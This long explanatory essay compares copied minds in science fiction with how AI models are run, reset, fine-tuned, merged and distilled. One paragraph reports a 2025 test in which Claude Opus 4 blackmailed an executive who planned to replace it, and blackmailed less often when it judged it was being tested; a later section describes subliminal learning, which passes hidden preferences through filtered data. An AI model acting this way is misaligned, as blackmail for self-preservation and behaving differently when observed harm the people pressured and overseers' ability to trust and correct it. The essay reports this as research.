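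Jollimore's second reply is harder to answer, but it only works if Samantha attends to everyone at once. If she takes turns, she could give one person her full attention at each moment. If she is thousands of instances, the one talking to Theodore has nobody else in its context, so he has its full attention for as long as it runs. That version raises Jollimore's earlier worry instead, because it is no longer clear that the same individual comes back the next morning.

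### When a company withdraws a model

When the OSes leave, a great many relationships end in one night. Something similar happens when a company withdraws a popular model, and the best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces its history in ChatGPT from its release on 13 May 2024. It was the default model for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. During the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 641 days after its release, this time with about two weeks' notice.

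*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described a practical dependence on it, for instance in a creative business. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Another user wrote, "I lost Solace today." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) cried all morning over a model that had felt like "a friend of my heart".

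Solace was one user's name for a model that everybody else was also using. A change of model does not erase the user's old chats or saved notes. Users lost access to the weights, which were the same for everyone, yet people wrote as though a particular individual had died.

These posts can't show how most users felt. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are likely to be the most upset and may exaggerate for effect. Wu's 61,846 original posts span eight months, which shows that the protest lasted well beyond the first shock, but these posts also come from people who chose to use the hashtag. Users of Replika, a companion app, showed more sadness after its maker removed erotic roleplay, according to a study described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) that compared their Reddit posts with posts about the arrival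 of GPT-5. They also wrote more often that their companion's personality had gone completely. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their AI companion more than a favourite app, car or game character. A pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more.

The OSes in *Her* decide to leave without their maker's involvement, whereas OpenAI made the decision to withdraw GPT-4o. One reason OpenAI preferred its successor, GPT-5, was that it produced less of what the company called "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", so some of what users missed may have been what OpenAI wanted to reduce. Theodore has nobody to petition when Samantha leaves, but GPT-4o's users could protest to OpenAI, and in August 2025 they got the model back.

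GPT-4o did not fully return, however. In late September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that it could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Developers could still use some fixed versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Wu found that the latest was from November 2024. OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later version that people had been talking to in ChatGPT.

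Some users tried to move their companions to GPT-5 by writing instructions that described the old personality. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, records that some succeeded, while one was grieving because the companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". Another user reported that GPT-5 had told them it was not the same companion. GPT-5 was right that the model had changed, but it had no memory of being GPT-4o to compare itself with.

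## What do Black Mirror and Pantheon get right about copying a mind and putting it to work?

*Black Mirror* and *Pantheon* are most accurate about what an owner can do with a mind stored as a file. The owner can start it from the same point every time, erase whatever it has learned since, and run it as often as they like. AI companies do all of this with their models. The two series are less accurate about speed. Their copies also begin as people who remember a life outside the machine, which no language model does.

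### The cookie in "White Christmas"

*Black Mirror* is a British anthology series by Charlie Brooker in which most episodes show a new technology leading to an unpleasant outcome. Its 2014 special "White Christmas" introduced the cookie, a digital copy of a person's mind. A woman, Greta, pays a company named Smartelligence to copy her mind so that the copy can run her house exactly as she likes it. A surgeon puts an implant under the skin of her head and removes it about a week later, once it has absorbed how her mind works. The copy remembers arriving for the operation and expects to go home, but she wakes up as what House of Geekery's *Black Mirrothon Part 7* (2018) calls "a formless mind".

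Matt, the company's technician, tells her she is a copy. When she starts screaming, he mutes her. He gives her a simulated body in a white room, which according to Black Mirror Wiki's *White Christmas* contains nothing but a control panel. From there she can work the lights, the heating, the alarm clock and the toaster in the real Greta's house. She refuses, so Matt turns a dial and makes three weeks pass for her in a few seconds. She has nothing to do and cannot sleep. When she refuses again, he makes six months pass, and she comes out desperate for work. Matt explains that the trick is to break the copies without letting them "snap completely". The company sells game developers the ones that do snap, to use as cannon fodder. Reactor's review calls the copy's job "effectively slavery".

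Sci-fi Interfaces' *Mind Crimes* (2017), a close study of the episode's technology, argues that the product would be a bad one even for a customer with no conscience. Greta's tastes will change while her copy sits in a white room, so the copy's judgement about toast will go out of date. The copy also has good reason to hate her. And since the company must already have removed the need for sleep, it could presumably have removed boredom too, and then the product would hardly need a human mind. Real assistants support this criticism, since a chatbot's memory feature could store Greta's preference as a short note, "likes her toast slightly underdone", for any instance to use. Brooker may not have minded wasting a mind on toast. The idea began as a joke about somebody putting a consciousness into a toaster, and the pettiness of the job is a large part of the horror.

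### A thousand years a minute

The episode's other cookie suffers far worse. Matt seems to have spent five years in a remote cabin with a man named Joe, and on Christmas Day he gets Joe to describe how he killed his former fiancée's father. In fact the cabin is a simulation and Joe is a copy, whose confession the police will use against the original. An officer then sets the copy's clock to 1,000 years per minute and leaves for the Christmas break, with Wizzard's "I Wish It Could Be Christmas Every Day" playing on repeat. After one day, the copy will have been there for:

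1,000 years × 60 minutes × 24 hours = 1,440,000 years

This is nearly five times as long as our species has existed. The song lasts about five minutes, so the copy would hear it around 150 billion times a day.

A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the copy is running about 526 million times faster than the officer. No conventional computer could do this. Nerve cells signal to each other in about a thousandth of a second. At the officer's setting, the computer would have to simulate each thousandth of a second of brain activity in about two trillionths of a second. Light travels about half a millimetre in that time, so a signal could not cross a chip. More chips would not help, because each moment of thought depends on the one before it.

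Language models have a similar limitation, since they write one token at a time. DeepSeek's models produced each answer about six times as fast as people speak, according to its figures for February 2025. Specialised hardware is much faster. The chip maker Cerebras reported in 2024 that a version of Llama 3 70B produced more than 2,000 tokens per second, over 500 times the speed of speech. The uploads in *Pantheon* can live "a year in a day", according to UBC Blogs' *Pantheon*, a student's essay on the series. That is 365 times normal speed, which is within this range.

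A large AI service gets most of its output by running many instances at once. DeepSeek's service produced about as many words every minute as one person could speak in a year without stopping, but each instance wrote only a tiny part of them.

Matt's punishment would not work on a chatbot either. Greta's copy suffers because she stays awake while nothing happens. A chatbot instance usually does no processing between messages, so a user who comes back after six months will find the conversation where they left it. To recreate the punishment, an operator would have to make the instance generate tokens for six months with nothing to respond to, and pay for the computing.

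### A thousand couples in "Hang the DJ"

The technology in "Hang the DJ" (2017) depends more on the number of copies than on their speed. Amy and Frank live in a walled community where a device called Coach assigns everyone a series of partners for fixed periods. They fall in love, Coach separates them, and they eventually climb the wall together. They turn out to be copies, and a dating app has simulated the couple 1,000 times. The copies rebelled to stay together in 998 simulations, so the app notifies the real Amy and Frank, who have never met, that they are a 99.8% match.

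Brooker first thought of this while discussing "White Christmas". When someone asked whether a copy's confession would count as evidence, he replied that the police could make the result more reliable by repeating the simulation with slightly different settings each time.

One rebellious couple could be a fluke, but if 998 out of 1,000 rebel, the true rate is very probably between 99.3% and 99.98%. Repetition only reduces the effect of chance. If the app had copied Frank's sense of humour wrongly, all 1,000 simulations would contain the same mistake, and the score would look just as precise.

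AI companies run tests that closely resemble the app's, putting copies of a model into an artificial situation and counting how often they rebel. In one that Anthropic published in June 2025, a model worked as an email assistant at an invented company and learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of the runs. Amy guesses that her world is a test, and this makes her more determined to break its rules. Claude, by contrast, was less likely to rebel when it concluded that it was being tested. In a version where it first had to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of those runs, compared with 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real.

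### Running a model many times to get a better answer

Developers also repeat a task to improve the work itself, which they call repeated sampling. Like forks of a conversation, instances that start from the same state will produce different attempts. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

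A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, and a 99.4% chance in 100. Repeated attempts are only useful if something can pick out the successful one, such as tests for a computer program or a checker for a mathematical proof.

Without a checker, a system can still choose the most common answer among many attempts, a method called voting. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model averaged 71.0% with a single answer per problem on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 30-problem contest for strong high-school students. Voting among 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, or 26 problems. Voting works because right answers are all the same, while wrong answers tend to differ. On the other four problems, the most common answer was wrong, and more attempts would probably have led to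 the same result. Newer models solve nearly all of these problems on the first try, but voting is still useful for harder ones.

DeepSeek had also trained R1-Zero by repetition. The model wrote several answers to each training problem, a program scored them, and the training process adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely. Later instances benefited from attempts they had no memory of. In "Hang the DJ", the 1,000 simulations leave only a score. Brooker has said that for the couples who did not rebel, "the system has served its purpose and your reality ends".

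### "USS Callister" and "Plaything"

Other episodes also explore who controls a copy. In "USS Callister" (2017), a programmer named Robert Daly uses DNA to copy his colleagues into a private version of an online game, where he torments the copies. DNA holds no memories, so this is the least plausible copying method in the series. The 2025 sequel, "USS Callister: Into Infinity", reveals that the head of Daly's company had copied Daly too, and left the copy alone at the centre of the game to build new planets for the players indefinitely.

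Nanette, one of the copied colleagues, finds this copy of Daly, and he offers to transfer her into the body of the original Nanette, who is in a coma. He starts to copy and paste her, but she realises that this would leave another Nanette behind to keep him company and demands that he cut and paste instead. Real computers also move a file to another machine by copying it and then deleting the first version. Nanette therefore has to trust Daly to delete the version of her that he wants to keep.

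The creatures in "Plaything" (2025) are the closest to AI in these episodes because they are the only ones that begin as software. They live in a 1990s computer game whose designer believes they are sentient. A game reviewer steals a copy, and over the next forty years he keeps adding scavenged hardware so the creatures can multiply and become more capable. Real AI also needs more hardware to grow in these ways.

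### Pantheon's uploads at work

*Pantheon*, an American animated series that Craig Silverstein created from short stories by Ken Liu, focuses more on the business of running copied minds. Liu, a former Microsoft software engineer, worked with the writers in the early stages, according to Freethink's *Pantheon creator Craig Silverstein on uploading our brains to the internet*. In the series, David Kim, a dying programmer at a company called Logorhythms, agrees to an experimental upload. The scan destroys his brain layer by layer, so unlike with Greta, no living original remains. Logorhythms tells his family that the upload failed, but it succeeded. The uploaded David does not know that he has died, and he goes on serving the company, as PopMatters' *Pantheon’s House of High-Tech Mirrors* describes.

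In Pantheon, Vinod Chanda, an engineer at a rival Indian company, never consents to being uploaded. His boss kidnaps him, kills him and uploads him. Chanda then repeats the same stretch of work in a loop, with no memory of his death, until some of the boss's earlier victims help him remember.

At first the companies run only the analytical parts of their uploads' minds and routinely wipe their memories. Logorhythms then discovers that uploads are more productive with the other parts restored, including those that form emotional ties, and David uses his to contact his family. Silverstein told Freethink that the idea came from a study of chess masters, which found that the emotional centres of their brains were active during play as well as the analytical ones. A study of human brains doesn't show that a language model needs emotions, but AI research gives some support to the general point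 that the useful part of a mind may be hard to separate from the rest. When researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, for example, its answers to unrelated questions also changed for the worse.

The series has several scenes in which somebody restarts, restores or duplicates an upload:

| Episode | Upload | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "Reign of Winter" (season 1) | Chanda | He keeps returning to the start of his loop without his memories |
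| "The Gods Will Not Be Slain" (season 1) | David | The running upload uses itself up, and the head of Logorhythms reveals that the company has another copy |
| "Crack Integrity" (season 2) | David | Caspian, a young programmer, tests a cure on this copy. It works, and the company deletes David anyway |
| "Apokalypsis" (season 2) | Caspian, now an upload himself | An AI called MIST rebuilds him from damaged data, which takes 20 years |
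| "Deep Time" (season 2) | David | A version of him helps his daughter Maddie, who oversees billions of simulated worlds |

David's second copy is an ordinary backup. AI companies keep backups of their models too, and a copy of the weights works as well as the original. The copy would not contain anything from conversations that took place after the company saved it, just as a copy of David from before his escape would not remember his reunion with Maddie.

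The cure is for a flaw in all uploads that erodes their minds, and does so faster the more processing power they use. The governments that own uploads know about the flaw and hide it from them. A model's weights don't wear out like this, because running the model doesn't change them. The nearest equivalent is a very long conversation, in which a model's answers often get worse as the context fills up. But the user can get a fresh instance by starting a new chat, with a short summary of the old conversation if it needs one.

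An upload might see that remedy as a kind of death. Laurie Lowell, the first person Logorhythms successfully uploaded, is losing her mind to the flaw. Before her last mission, she asks her husband not to recover her from the company's files in Norway.

### "Lena" and the saved state

"Lena", a 2021 short story by the British writer qntm, is the closest match to how AI companies work. It is written as an encyclopedia article about a file. In 2031 researchers scan the brain of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, and make the first scan that runs without quickly crashing. For years the researchers share it only with his permission. Then it spreads without his consent, and the courts rule that he has no right to control it. By the time of the article, copies of him have lived more than 152 billion years in total. The title refers to a photograph of a Swedish model that engineers used for decades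 as a standard test image.

Every copy of Acevedo wakes up believing it is the same moment in 2031, pleased that the scan worked and keen to help. People scanned later know what happens to uploads and wake in terror, so their owners have to spend time making them cooperate. Acevedo's users have found by trial and error that he works best if they tell him it is 2033, and they avoid telling him that the original Acevedo is dead.

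Chatbots also begin every task from the same saved state, which consists of the weights and the standing instructions. Developers try different instructions to see which produce the best work. The instructions often include the date, normally the real one, because the weights contain nothing about events after the model's training.

Resets are just as routine. When researchers test a model on programming tasks, they give each attempt a new context and a clean copy of the same files, so one attempt cannot affect the next. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, has saved checkpoints automatically since September 2025. If a change goes wrong, the user can restore the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. If they rewind the conversation, the instance has no record of its mistake and may repeat it unless the user warns it.

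The companies in *Pantheon* have to remove memories that their workers would otherwise keep. AI companies face the opposite problem, because their instances forget by default. This is often a nuisance, since each new instance has to learn the job again.

qntm did not intend "Lena" mainly as a forecast. MetaFilter's *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022) links to a follow-up that qntm titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading". A commenter there notes that readers had discussed hypothetical uploads at length and had barely touched on what the story said about the present day. In the follow-up, qntm points to people who already do hidden work for others, and whom society treats as less than human. The resemblance to chatbots therefore comes partly from the way companies were already treating labour, as something a customer can order in any quantity without meeting the worker.

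### Copies that used to be people

Greta's copy, David and Joe's copy all find out that somebody else owns them, and most of the drama in their stories comes from the lives they had before. Greta's copy knows what toast tastes like but will never eat it again. David has a wife and daughter. Joe's copy feels guilty about a killing that only the original carried out.

A language model has no such past. Developers start with random weights and train them to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text written by millions of people. Further training then gives the model the habits of an assistant. It never had a home or a body to lose, or an earlier self whose plans were interrupted. It can still write a moving account of being trapped in a white room, because its training text includes many stories about captivity and, very probably, discussions of "White Christmas". Such an account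 is evidence of what the model has learned from people's writing, but by itself it is poor evidence that the model has felt anything of the kind.

The difference also explains why Smartelligence needs Matt. A copied person arrives with her own wishes, and she does not want to do housework. A chatbot's developer trains cooperation into the weights before release, so every instance cooperates from the start. Matt breaks the copy through solitude, which only works if she finds it unbearable. Training also steers a model towards some behaviour and away from the rest, so one could call it another way of breaking a mind, but it changes numbers by calculation and would work in the same way on a system that felt nothing.

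### Is it wrong to make a copy work?

The argument against using copied workers is simplest for uploads. Greta's copy has the same memories, attachments and fears as Greta, so the reasons it is wrong to lock up Greta and force her to work should also apply to her copy. Matt and his customers tell themselves that the copy is only code. Sci-fi Interfaces argues that people could just as easily excuse cruelty to humans by calling them only atoms.

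Copying can also make the wrong much larger. An owner can run a thousand copies of a mistreated worker, or speed one up until it experiences centuries in a minute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm to simulated beings that can suffer. Sci-fi Interfaces gives the example of a very advanced AI that simulates whole populations to predict a disaster and erases them once it has the answer. "Hang the DJ", which most viewers take as a love story, is a gentle version of this.

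Consent does not settle whether it is acceptable to put a copy to work. Greta's copy remembers agreeing to the operation, but she agreed as a customer who expected to enjoy the results. David agreed to be uploaded, but not to years of unpaid work. Acevedo gave his permission at first, but the courts later made it irrelevant. No modern democracy would enforce a contract to become a slave, even if the person signed it knowingly.

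The usual reply is that this depends on whether the copy can suffer. If it can't, Matt's treatment of it is no worse than adjusting a thermostat. *Black Mirror* removes the doubt for viewers by showing them the copy's face inside the white room, but Matt sees only an egg-shaped device with a blue light. He could safely conclude little from her pleas, as the comedy *The Good Place* shows. Its artificial assistant, Janet, begs for her life and holds up a photograph of her children whenever somebody approaches her reset button. When they back away, she cheerfully reminds them that she isn't human and that the photograph is a stock photo.

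The reply is much weaker against uploads than against chatbots. If a program reproduces everything in Greta's brain that matters for her feelings, there is a strong case that it feels what she would feel, although some philosophers think that no simulation could be conscious. For a chatbot, the evidence is weaker in both directions. It could have learned to plead from human writing, as Janet's makers could have programmed her to, and its training could equally have produced a calm denial of suffering. Some developers take precautions that require little effort in the meantime. In August 2025 Anthropic let two Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, while stating that it was highly uncertain whether the models have any moral status.

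Sci-fi Interfaces proposes, as a rule for designers, that giving an AI any desire beyond its purpose and abilities is cruel. A worker built to this rule would be spared Greta's misery, and its owner could cite its contentment as proof that nothing is wrong. But contentment can have bad causes, as it does for Acevedo's copies, who are content because their users lie to them about the year.

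## What happens when copies drift apart or merge?

The copies in *Black Mirror* and *Pantheon* mostly have owners, who decide how long each one runs and what it remembers. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), software people copy themselves for their own reasons, and the copies may spend centuries apart. Some later merge back into one person. Real models also drift apart, and engineers can combine them, but none of their methods produces a single mind with both sets of memories.

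### A thousand clones of Carter-Zimmerman

*Diaspora* begins in 2975, when most of humanity lives as software. These people, called citizens, live in simulated worlds inside computers called polises, and their minds can run about 800 times as fast as a human brain. Two smaller groups still have bodies. The gleisners are software minds in robots, and the fleshers remain biological.

The main character, Yatima, is closer to an AI than the copied people in *Black Mirror*, because Yatima never had a human life. In Egan's *Orphanogenesis* (1997), the novel's opening chapter, a program grows Yatima from a "mind seed", a string of a billion short instructions that works like a genome. The program fills a region of memory with a hundred trillion copies of the seed. Each copy carries out different instructions depending on the data around it, much as the cells of an embryo do. Some build the channel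 Yatima uses for hearing, and others build the one for vision. Instances of a language model also behave differently depending on their context, but no one assembles the results into a single mind.

Early in the novel, two neutron stars collide millions of years earlier than anyone expected, and the burst of gamma rays destroys Earth's atmosphere. The citizens of Carter-Zimmerman, a polis devoted to physics, want to know what their theories missed. According to Kirkus Reviews, they spend a millennium on wormhole technology, which fails. They then make a thousand clones of the whole polis, including its hardware and citizens. They send the clones, each about ten centimetres long, to different stars at less than the speed of light.

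Egan first described the copying in a 1995 story that became a chapter of the novel. In *Mammoth Books Presents Wang's Carpets* (2012), a reissue of the story, a citizen named Paolo Venetti lies in a simulated bath and waits to learn which copy he will be. One chime means he is the Paolo who stayed on Earth. Two mean he has reached a lifeless system, three mean the probes have found life, and four to six mean they have found intelligent aliens of increasing ability. He hears three and laughs with delight. His ship has been travelling for centuries since the copying, which he experiences as having happened a moment ago.

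Other Paolos hear other chimes, and from then on they have less and less in common with him. They can't easily keep in touch either, because this Paolo is at Vega, 25 light years from Earth, and a question and its answer take 50 years. A citizen who stayed awake at full speed would experience the wait as 40,000 years.

Egan had already explored this kind of drift in *Permutation City* (1994), where rich people pay for software Copies of themselves. According to Farnell's *Attempting Immortality* (2000), a Copy starts to diverge from its original as soon as it becomes conscious, and the two become "irreversibly different people". *Diaspora* keeps this idea but drops most of the distress about it. The Copies in *Permutation City* depend on computing time that somebody has to buy, and even the richest run seventeen times slower than a human. The citizens of *Diaspora* don't have these worries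 and have had nine centuries to get used to being software.

### How clones merge, and what it means to lose one

Before they are copied, citizens decide under what conditions a clone should wake. Paolo runs a non-conscious model of himself that is detailed enough to predict his feelings, and concludes that he would enjoy exploring even barren planets. Many of his friends decide otherwise, and more than half of the people aboard would stay asleep in a lifeless system.

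Clones can also merge again, but only "under some circumstances", according to Yee's (2000) review of *Diaspora*. One of these is presumably consent. In Konishi, the polis where Yatima grows up, nobody can alter a citizen's mind without permission. *Orphanogenesis* makes clear that the founders built this rule into the deepest level of the polis. As a result, a citizen who goes mad may be too damaged to authorise help and can suffer for an enormously long time. A merge changes both minds, so under a rule like this both clones would have to agree.

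Clones should find it easiest to agree soon after they split, when they still want the same things. After a few centuries, one may love somebody the other has never met, or regret a decision the other still defends. A merged citizen could remember both lives but could hardly hold both opinions, so somebody would have to choose between them. The longer the clones have been apart, the more merging them resembles making a third person.

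Citizens can also use a milder option, the "mind graft", to pass on a state of mind or an experience without joining two whole minds. Near the end of the novel's chapter *Wang's Carpets*, Paolo's companion Elena is sending a clone of herself to another part of the expedition. Paolo has just seen the first known alien consciousness, on the planet Orpheus. He asks Elena to offer grafts to the Paolos who missed it so that they won't be jealous. She replies that he should have asked before she cloned herself. The Elena he is talking to can no longer decide what her clone will do, even though they were the same person until recently.

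In the same scene, a beam is carrying Elena's clone through the dust around Vega, and Paolo thinks he sees some of it scatter. He wonders whether her mind is scattering with it, then decides that it is best not to think about that. He is clearly uneasy, even though the Elena beside him is safe. If the clone did not survive, Elena would still have all the memories from before the copying, and only the clone's experiences since then would be lost.

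On this view the loss grows with time. If a clone is never woken because its star is barren, almost nothing is lost that its siblings don't have, and its original agreed to this in advance. If a Paolo were destroyed after the discovery at Orpheus, that discovery would be lost unless he had already sent a report or a graft. The death of Liana, the partner of Paolo's father Orlando, is a different kind of loss, because she is a flesher who dies after the gamma-ray burst without being uploaded, and no other version of her exists.

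### Orlando's chain of altered clones

Paolo's clones become different because they live in different places, while Orlando makes his different on purpose. Before the disaster, Orlando led the Bridgers, a community of fleshers near the ruins of Atlanta. Other groups of fleshers had changed their genes so much that they could no longer understand one another, and one group had bred out speech. The Bridgers altered their own minds in small steps to fill the gaps between these groups. Rynn (2018), in the forum thread *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, recalls that no Bridger was more than four people away from the most different mind.

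Orlando later becomes a citizen and uses the method on himself to talk to an alien. He makes a series of clones, each with a mind slightly different from the one before, until the last can communicate with the alien. A message then passes along the chain.

Suppose two minds can understand each other if they are no more than one step apart, and the alien is ten steps from Orlando. Nine clones are enough to fill the gap, but each of the ten exchanges may lose some meaning. If each exchange preserves 95%, about 60% remains at the end. Adding more clones would make each exchange easier but create more chances for error.

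The chain works only because the clones differ. Orlando can talk to his nearest clone almost as he would talk to himself, but the clone nearest the alien may be nearly as strange to him as the alien is. The clones would also be hard to merge back into one Orlando, because a merge would have to give up the differences he made them for or fit them all into one mind.

### A warship in twenty pieces

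In Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013), the copies drift apart because a link fails. The narrator, Justice of Toren, is a warship of the Radch empire. Its AI sees, hears and acts through thousands of "ancillaries", the bodies of conquered people whose personalities the empire has destroyed.

Leckie first planned to rely on an invented technology that she wouldn't explain, but she found this unsatisfying and began reading about the brain. One condition that interested her was alien hand syndrome, in which a person's hand does things they didn't intend and can't stop. She wondered how a ship would cope if part of it did, thought or felt things the ship did not want. To keep such a character manageable, she wrote mostly about one unit of twenty bodies and eventually about a single body.

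One Esk, the unit of twenty, collects songs and likes to sing in several voices at once. The ship's other units do not, so the parts of the ship have slightly different tastes even while the link is working.

One night, One Esk is watching the streets of an occupied city through twenty bodies when something blocks the signals between them. Each body can now see only through its own eyes, but they still act much alike because they share the same past and orders. When the signal returns, they are One Esk again, with twenty different memories of the time between. This is a merge in Egan's sense, and it is easy because the bodies were apart so briefly.

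The second separation is permanent. The ruler of the Radch orders One Esk to shoot Lieutenant Awn, an officer it loves. One Esk obeys, and then one of its bodies shoots the ruler. The ship is destroyed in the fighting that follows, and only one body, One Esk Nineteen, escapes. Nineteen years later it calls itself Breq and is looking for a gun that can kill the ruler. Breq has the ship's memories but only one body, and misses the others.

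Each ancillary has a complete, working brain, so when the link between them fails, there are suddenly twenty minds. A real large model would not break up this way, because if the connection between the chips running it failed, none of them could produce the next word alone. Instances of a chatbot are each complete, as ancillaries are, but normally no link connects them.

### A ruler divided against herself

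The ruler, Anaander Mianaai, also has thousands of bodies and has governed with them for three thousand years. About a thousand years before the main events, she ordered the killing of nearly everyone in a rebellious star system. Part of her came to regret it and wants to stop conquering new worlds and making ancillaries, while another part wants to continue. Each side works against the other in secret, because open disagreement would mean civil war.

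The ruler's bodies still exchange information, but the two sides have learned to hide things from each other. This weakens Leckie's suggestion that good enough communication could make many brains into one person, since communication does not help if some of them have reason to lie. The geth in *Mass Effect* also divide into factions, although they are networked machines.

One side of Anaander has also tampered with Justice of Toren, so the ship has been hiding some of its own actions from itself. Split-brain patients do something similar when they invent a reason for picking up a spoon and believe it. Leckie thinks such stories may be what holds a person together, and that people usually don't notice how much they are covering up. If she is right, a badly divided mind could sincerely describe itself as whole for a long time. Breq eventually tells Anaander about the split in front of several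 of her bodies, so the ruler can no longer pretend, and the civil war begins.

### How further training makes copies differ

Two conversations with a chatbot can reach opposite conclusions, but neither changes the model's weights. Anaander's two sides have changed permanently, so the real equivalent is to train copies of the same weights further on different material. A company could then have two models that share nearly all of their training but behave quite differently.

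Such training can be very cheap because it does not need to change every weight separately. A common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out how it works. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves the original table, *W*₀, alone and adds a correction to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

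*B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. Multiplying them gives a table the same size as the original. The rank, *r*, is the width of *B* and the height of *A*, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only *A* and *B*.

A square table with 8,192 rows and columns, the width of Llama 3 70B, has about 67 million numbers. At rank 8, *A* and *B* together have 131,072, about 0.2% as many. An operator can therefore keep one copy of the original weights and hundreds of small corrections, and switch versions by changing the correction.

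Citizens in *Diaspora* can similarly install an "outlook", a package of values and beliefs that acts directly on the mind. After watching the fleshers die, Yatima's friend Inoshiro installs one and stops caring about the physical world. Yatima tries to persuade Inoshiro to leave for Carter-Zimmerman and fails, because the outlook reinforces itself. By contrast, the operator can remove a LoRA correction and get the original model back exactly, whatever the altered model has been writing about its own values.

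### Averaging two sets of weights

The most literal way to merge two models is to average their weights. Each weight in the new model is halfway between the corresponding weights in the two originals. The originals must have the same layout, and the result is one model of the same size.

Whether the result works well depends on how the two models were made. Suppose a tiny model has two weights and multiplies its input by the first, then by the second. The table shows its output for an input of 1.

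| How the copies were made | Copy A | Copy B | Average of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately from different starts | Weights 1 and 6, output 6 | Weights 6 and 1, output 6 | Weights 3.5 and 3.5, output 12.25 |
| Trained a little from a shared start of 2 and 3 | Weights 2.2 and 3, output 6.6 | Weights 2 and 3.2, output 6.4 | Weights 2.1 and 3.1, output 6.51 |

The first two copies do exactly the same thing in different ways, but their average does something else. The second pair have barely moved from their shared start, and their average gives almost exactly 6.5, the midpoint of their two outputs.

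Large models behave in broadly the same way, so engineers usually average only models that come from one parent. Meta did this with Llama 3, averaging versions that it had trained on different data or with different settings. The averaged model can be better than any of the versions that went into it, because some of their errors cancel out.

Averaging weights, however, does nothing for two instances that have simply had different conversations. Their weights are identical, so the average is the same file. Their different histories are in their contexts and key-value caches, and the caches are no easier to combine. The thousandth entry in one may belong to a word about Orpheus and the thousandth entry in the other to a word about toast, so their average would describe neither.

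In a second toy model, a developer instead trains each copy to remember a different planet. Copy A learns about Orpheus by raising its first weight from 0 to 1, and copy B learns about the other planet by raising its second weight from 0 to 1. Averaging the copies makes both weights 0.5. If a weight must be at least 0.8 for the model to answer a question about that planet correctly, the averaged model has lost both memories. Adding the two changes would make both weights 1 and keep both memories. Adding changes sometimes works with real models too, but a real memory depends on many weights that other memories also use, so adding one change can spoil another.

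The closest easy equivalent to Egan's merge today is pasting the text of both conversations into a new one, which is much cruder. An instance can then answer questions about either conversation and even identify where they disagree. But a merged Paolo would remember being in both places, while the instance has only the words, without the rest of the state behind them, and processes them as two documents in one conversation.

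### Training one model on another's output

Distillation avoids the problem of matching up weights. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes the usual purpose as getting much of a strong model's performance from a model that is cheaper to run.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two main versions of distillation. In soft distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. In hard distillation, it trains only on the text the teacher produced. If the teacher gives "owl" a probability of 60% and "cat" 30%, soft distillation can teach the student both figures from one example. With hard distillation, the student gets only one word from each example,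 so it needs many examples to learn the same proportions.

A developer could distil two diverged copies into one student by training it on answers from both. If one copy had become good at law and the other at chemistry, the student might become good at both, which averaging would not guarantee. But the student can learn only from what the copies produce, so it would have almost no way to learn about a conversation that neither wrote about. If one copy did describe the conversation, the student would learn to repeat that description, as a biographer can learn the events of someone else's life.

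Distillation can also pass on things that nobody intended to teach.

### Passing on a preference through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student could pick up a teacher's preference for an animal from lists of numbers. They named the effect subliminal learning. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as the owl, and asked it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
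2. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They trained a student, which began with the same weights as the teacher, on the remaining numbers. The student never received the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student often named the teacher's animal. The effect appeared reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it appeared for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

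Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen and found that the effect occurred with more animals but was fragile. They trained students on 10,000 lists, then asked each student 50 questions 100 times. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher could raise this to 97.9%, but the increase depended on the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions. The default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba. When they used that prompt in both training and testing, the figure peaked at 50.4%. The table shows how often students trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves.

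| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no system prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

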